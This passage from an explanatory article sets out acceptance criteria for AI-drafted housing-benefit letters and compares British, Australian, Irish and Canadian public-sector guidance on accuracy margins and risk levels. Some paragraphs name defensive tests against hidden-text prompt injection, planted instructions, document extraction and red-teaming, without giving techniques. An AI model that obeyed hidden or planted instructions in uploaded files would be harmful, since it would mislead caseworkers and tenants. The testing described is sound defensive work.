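| Purpose | Staff use it only for housing-benefit letters | It can only read case files and save drafts, and it rejects other tasks | Inspect its permissions and attempt 100 other tasks |
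| Added: accuracy | – | At most 0.25% of drafts are wrong | Rework 1,200 past cases |
| Added: hidden text | – | Text that caseworkers can't see never reaches the model | Upload documents with text hidden in many different ways |

The numbers need some margin. If caseworkers catch exactly 60 of 100 planted errors, their true rate could be nearer 50%, and the limit on wrong drafts would then fall from 0.25% to 0.2%. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 60%, the city would want them to catch about 69. The hidden-text requirement isn't a percentage, because an attacker would keep using any method that worked. The city could turn each upload into an image and give the model only the text visible in it. Ordinary software could also calculate the award from figures a caseworker has confirmed, so that the model writes only the explanation.

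Regulators already recommend parts of this. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to document target accuracy rates and the tolerance they will accept, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which are close to planting errors because they use deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful.

Australian government guidance comes closest to a table like the city's. The Digital Transformation Agency's *6. Reliability and safety* advises teams to consider setting acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable" and would be expected to control the relevant harms. The second condition matters because "the servers are in the city" already meets the first. Where the servers are affects who can get at tenants' files, but not whether the amounts are right. The guidance also recommends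 a test plan, a report with the result of each test case, and continued monitoring against the same criteria. Its questions for suppliers cover overseas hosting, foreign laws and how the supplier evaluated the model, so teams have to consider both kinds of evidence.

But the Australian guidance leaves the numbers to each agency. For high-stakes decisions it recommends "a very high level of accuracy" and a clear process for borderline cases. One agency could take that to mean 99%, which would allow 100 wrong drafts a month in the city's case, and another could take it to mean 99.99%, which would allow one.

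Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) published guidelines for public bodies on 30 June 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* (2026). NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* includes a worked example of a chatbot for a department that handles several hundred thousand public enquiries a year. The chatbot runs an open-source model on a private cloud, tells people that they are dealing with AI and gives a source for every answer. It only informs people and directs them to the right procedure, and caseworkers still make the decisions. As described, it meets the five criteria, although nobody approves each answer before a member of the public reads it.

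The department in the example also tests the chatbot's accuracy on a standard set of questions, attacks it with planted instructions, tries to extract internal documents through the public page and hires outsiders for red-teaming. It has a tested way to switch off the public and internal versions separately. NCSC-IE wants public bodies to set their readiness criteria before testing starts, as the city should, but it gives no pass mark for the chatbot. If the department handled 300,000 enquiries a year, 99% accuracy would mean 3,000 wrong answers and 99.9% would mean 300.

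The chatbot has an advantage over the city's application because only authorised staff can add documents to the collection it draws on, while the city has to accept documents from strangers. Another of NCSC-IE's examples, an office assistant for about 500 staff, is closer to the city's case. The department warns staff that the assistant processes everything in an uploaded file, including hidden text, and tells them to upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected. That advice is reasonable for someone with one report to summarise, but caseworkers with 10,000 letters to check couldn't inspect every file.

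### When the criteria may be enough

Suppose the city also uses a model to write short descriptions of events in its parks. The material is public, a staff member compares each description with the organiser's form, and the model has no access to anything else. If 4% of the descriptions give the wrong start time and staff miss some of them, a few people will turn up early and complain, and the city can fix the page in a minute. Testing 1,200 descriptions would probably take longer than writing a year's worth by hand. For a use like this, the five criteria may well be enough.

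They are enough because a mistake does little harm, someone will soon notice it, and the city can easily undo it. With housing benefit, however, the city can pay a tenant the missing money later, but it can't always reverse an eviction. A tenant who is wrongly refused may also believe the decision and never apply again, so the error stays uncorrected even though the law allowed an appeal.

Australian agencies have to sort uses in roughly this way. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, a team first rates the risks of a use. If all of them are low, an approving officer can end the assessment, with plans for monitoring and later review. If any risk is medium or high, the team has to complete a much longer assessment. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to introduce this process for uses covered by the government's AI policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's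 *3. Inherent risk assessment* defines the risk to rate as the risk before the team adds new safeguards. The city therefore couldn't use its plan to have a caseworker sign the benefit letters as a reason to rate them low-risk.

Canada's federal government also considers the stakes before the safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns systems that make or support administrative decisions to one of four levels, based on 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Good answers on mitigation can reduce the risk score by only 15%. The level depends partly on how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Higher levels require more human involvement and stricter expert review. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive's rules apply even when an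 officer makes the final decision.

One odd instruction in the Canadian tool is to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer to a question is unknown. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, it means a department that knows little about its system could get a lower impact level than one that has investigated it.

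For applications that fall between the park events and the benefit letters, a small test is often worth the time. Checking 30 cases takes about a day and would expose a very bad model, though finding no errors wouldn't rule out an error rate just under 10%. NCSC-IE's office assistant gets a four-week pilot with a small group of staff. The department forbids them to enter case files or personal data and reviews the logs every month for signs that they have.

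The city would need a similar check on its events software, because a caseworker who likes its writing might paste in a tenant's file and ask for a clearer explanation of a refusal.
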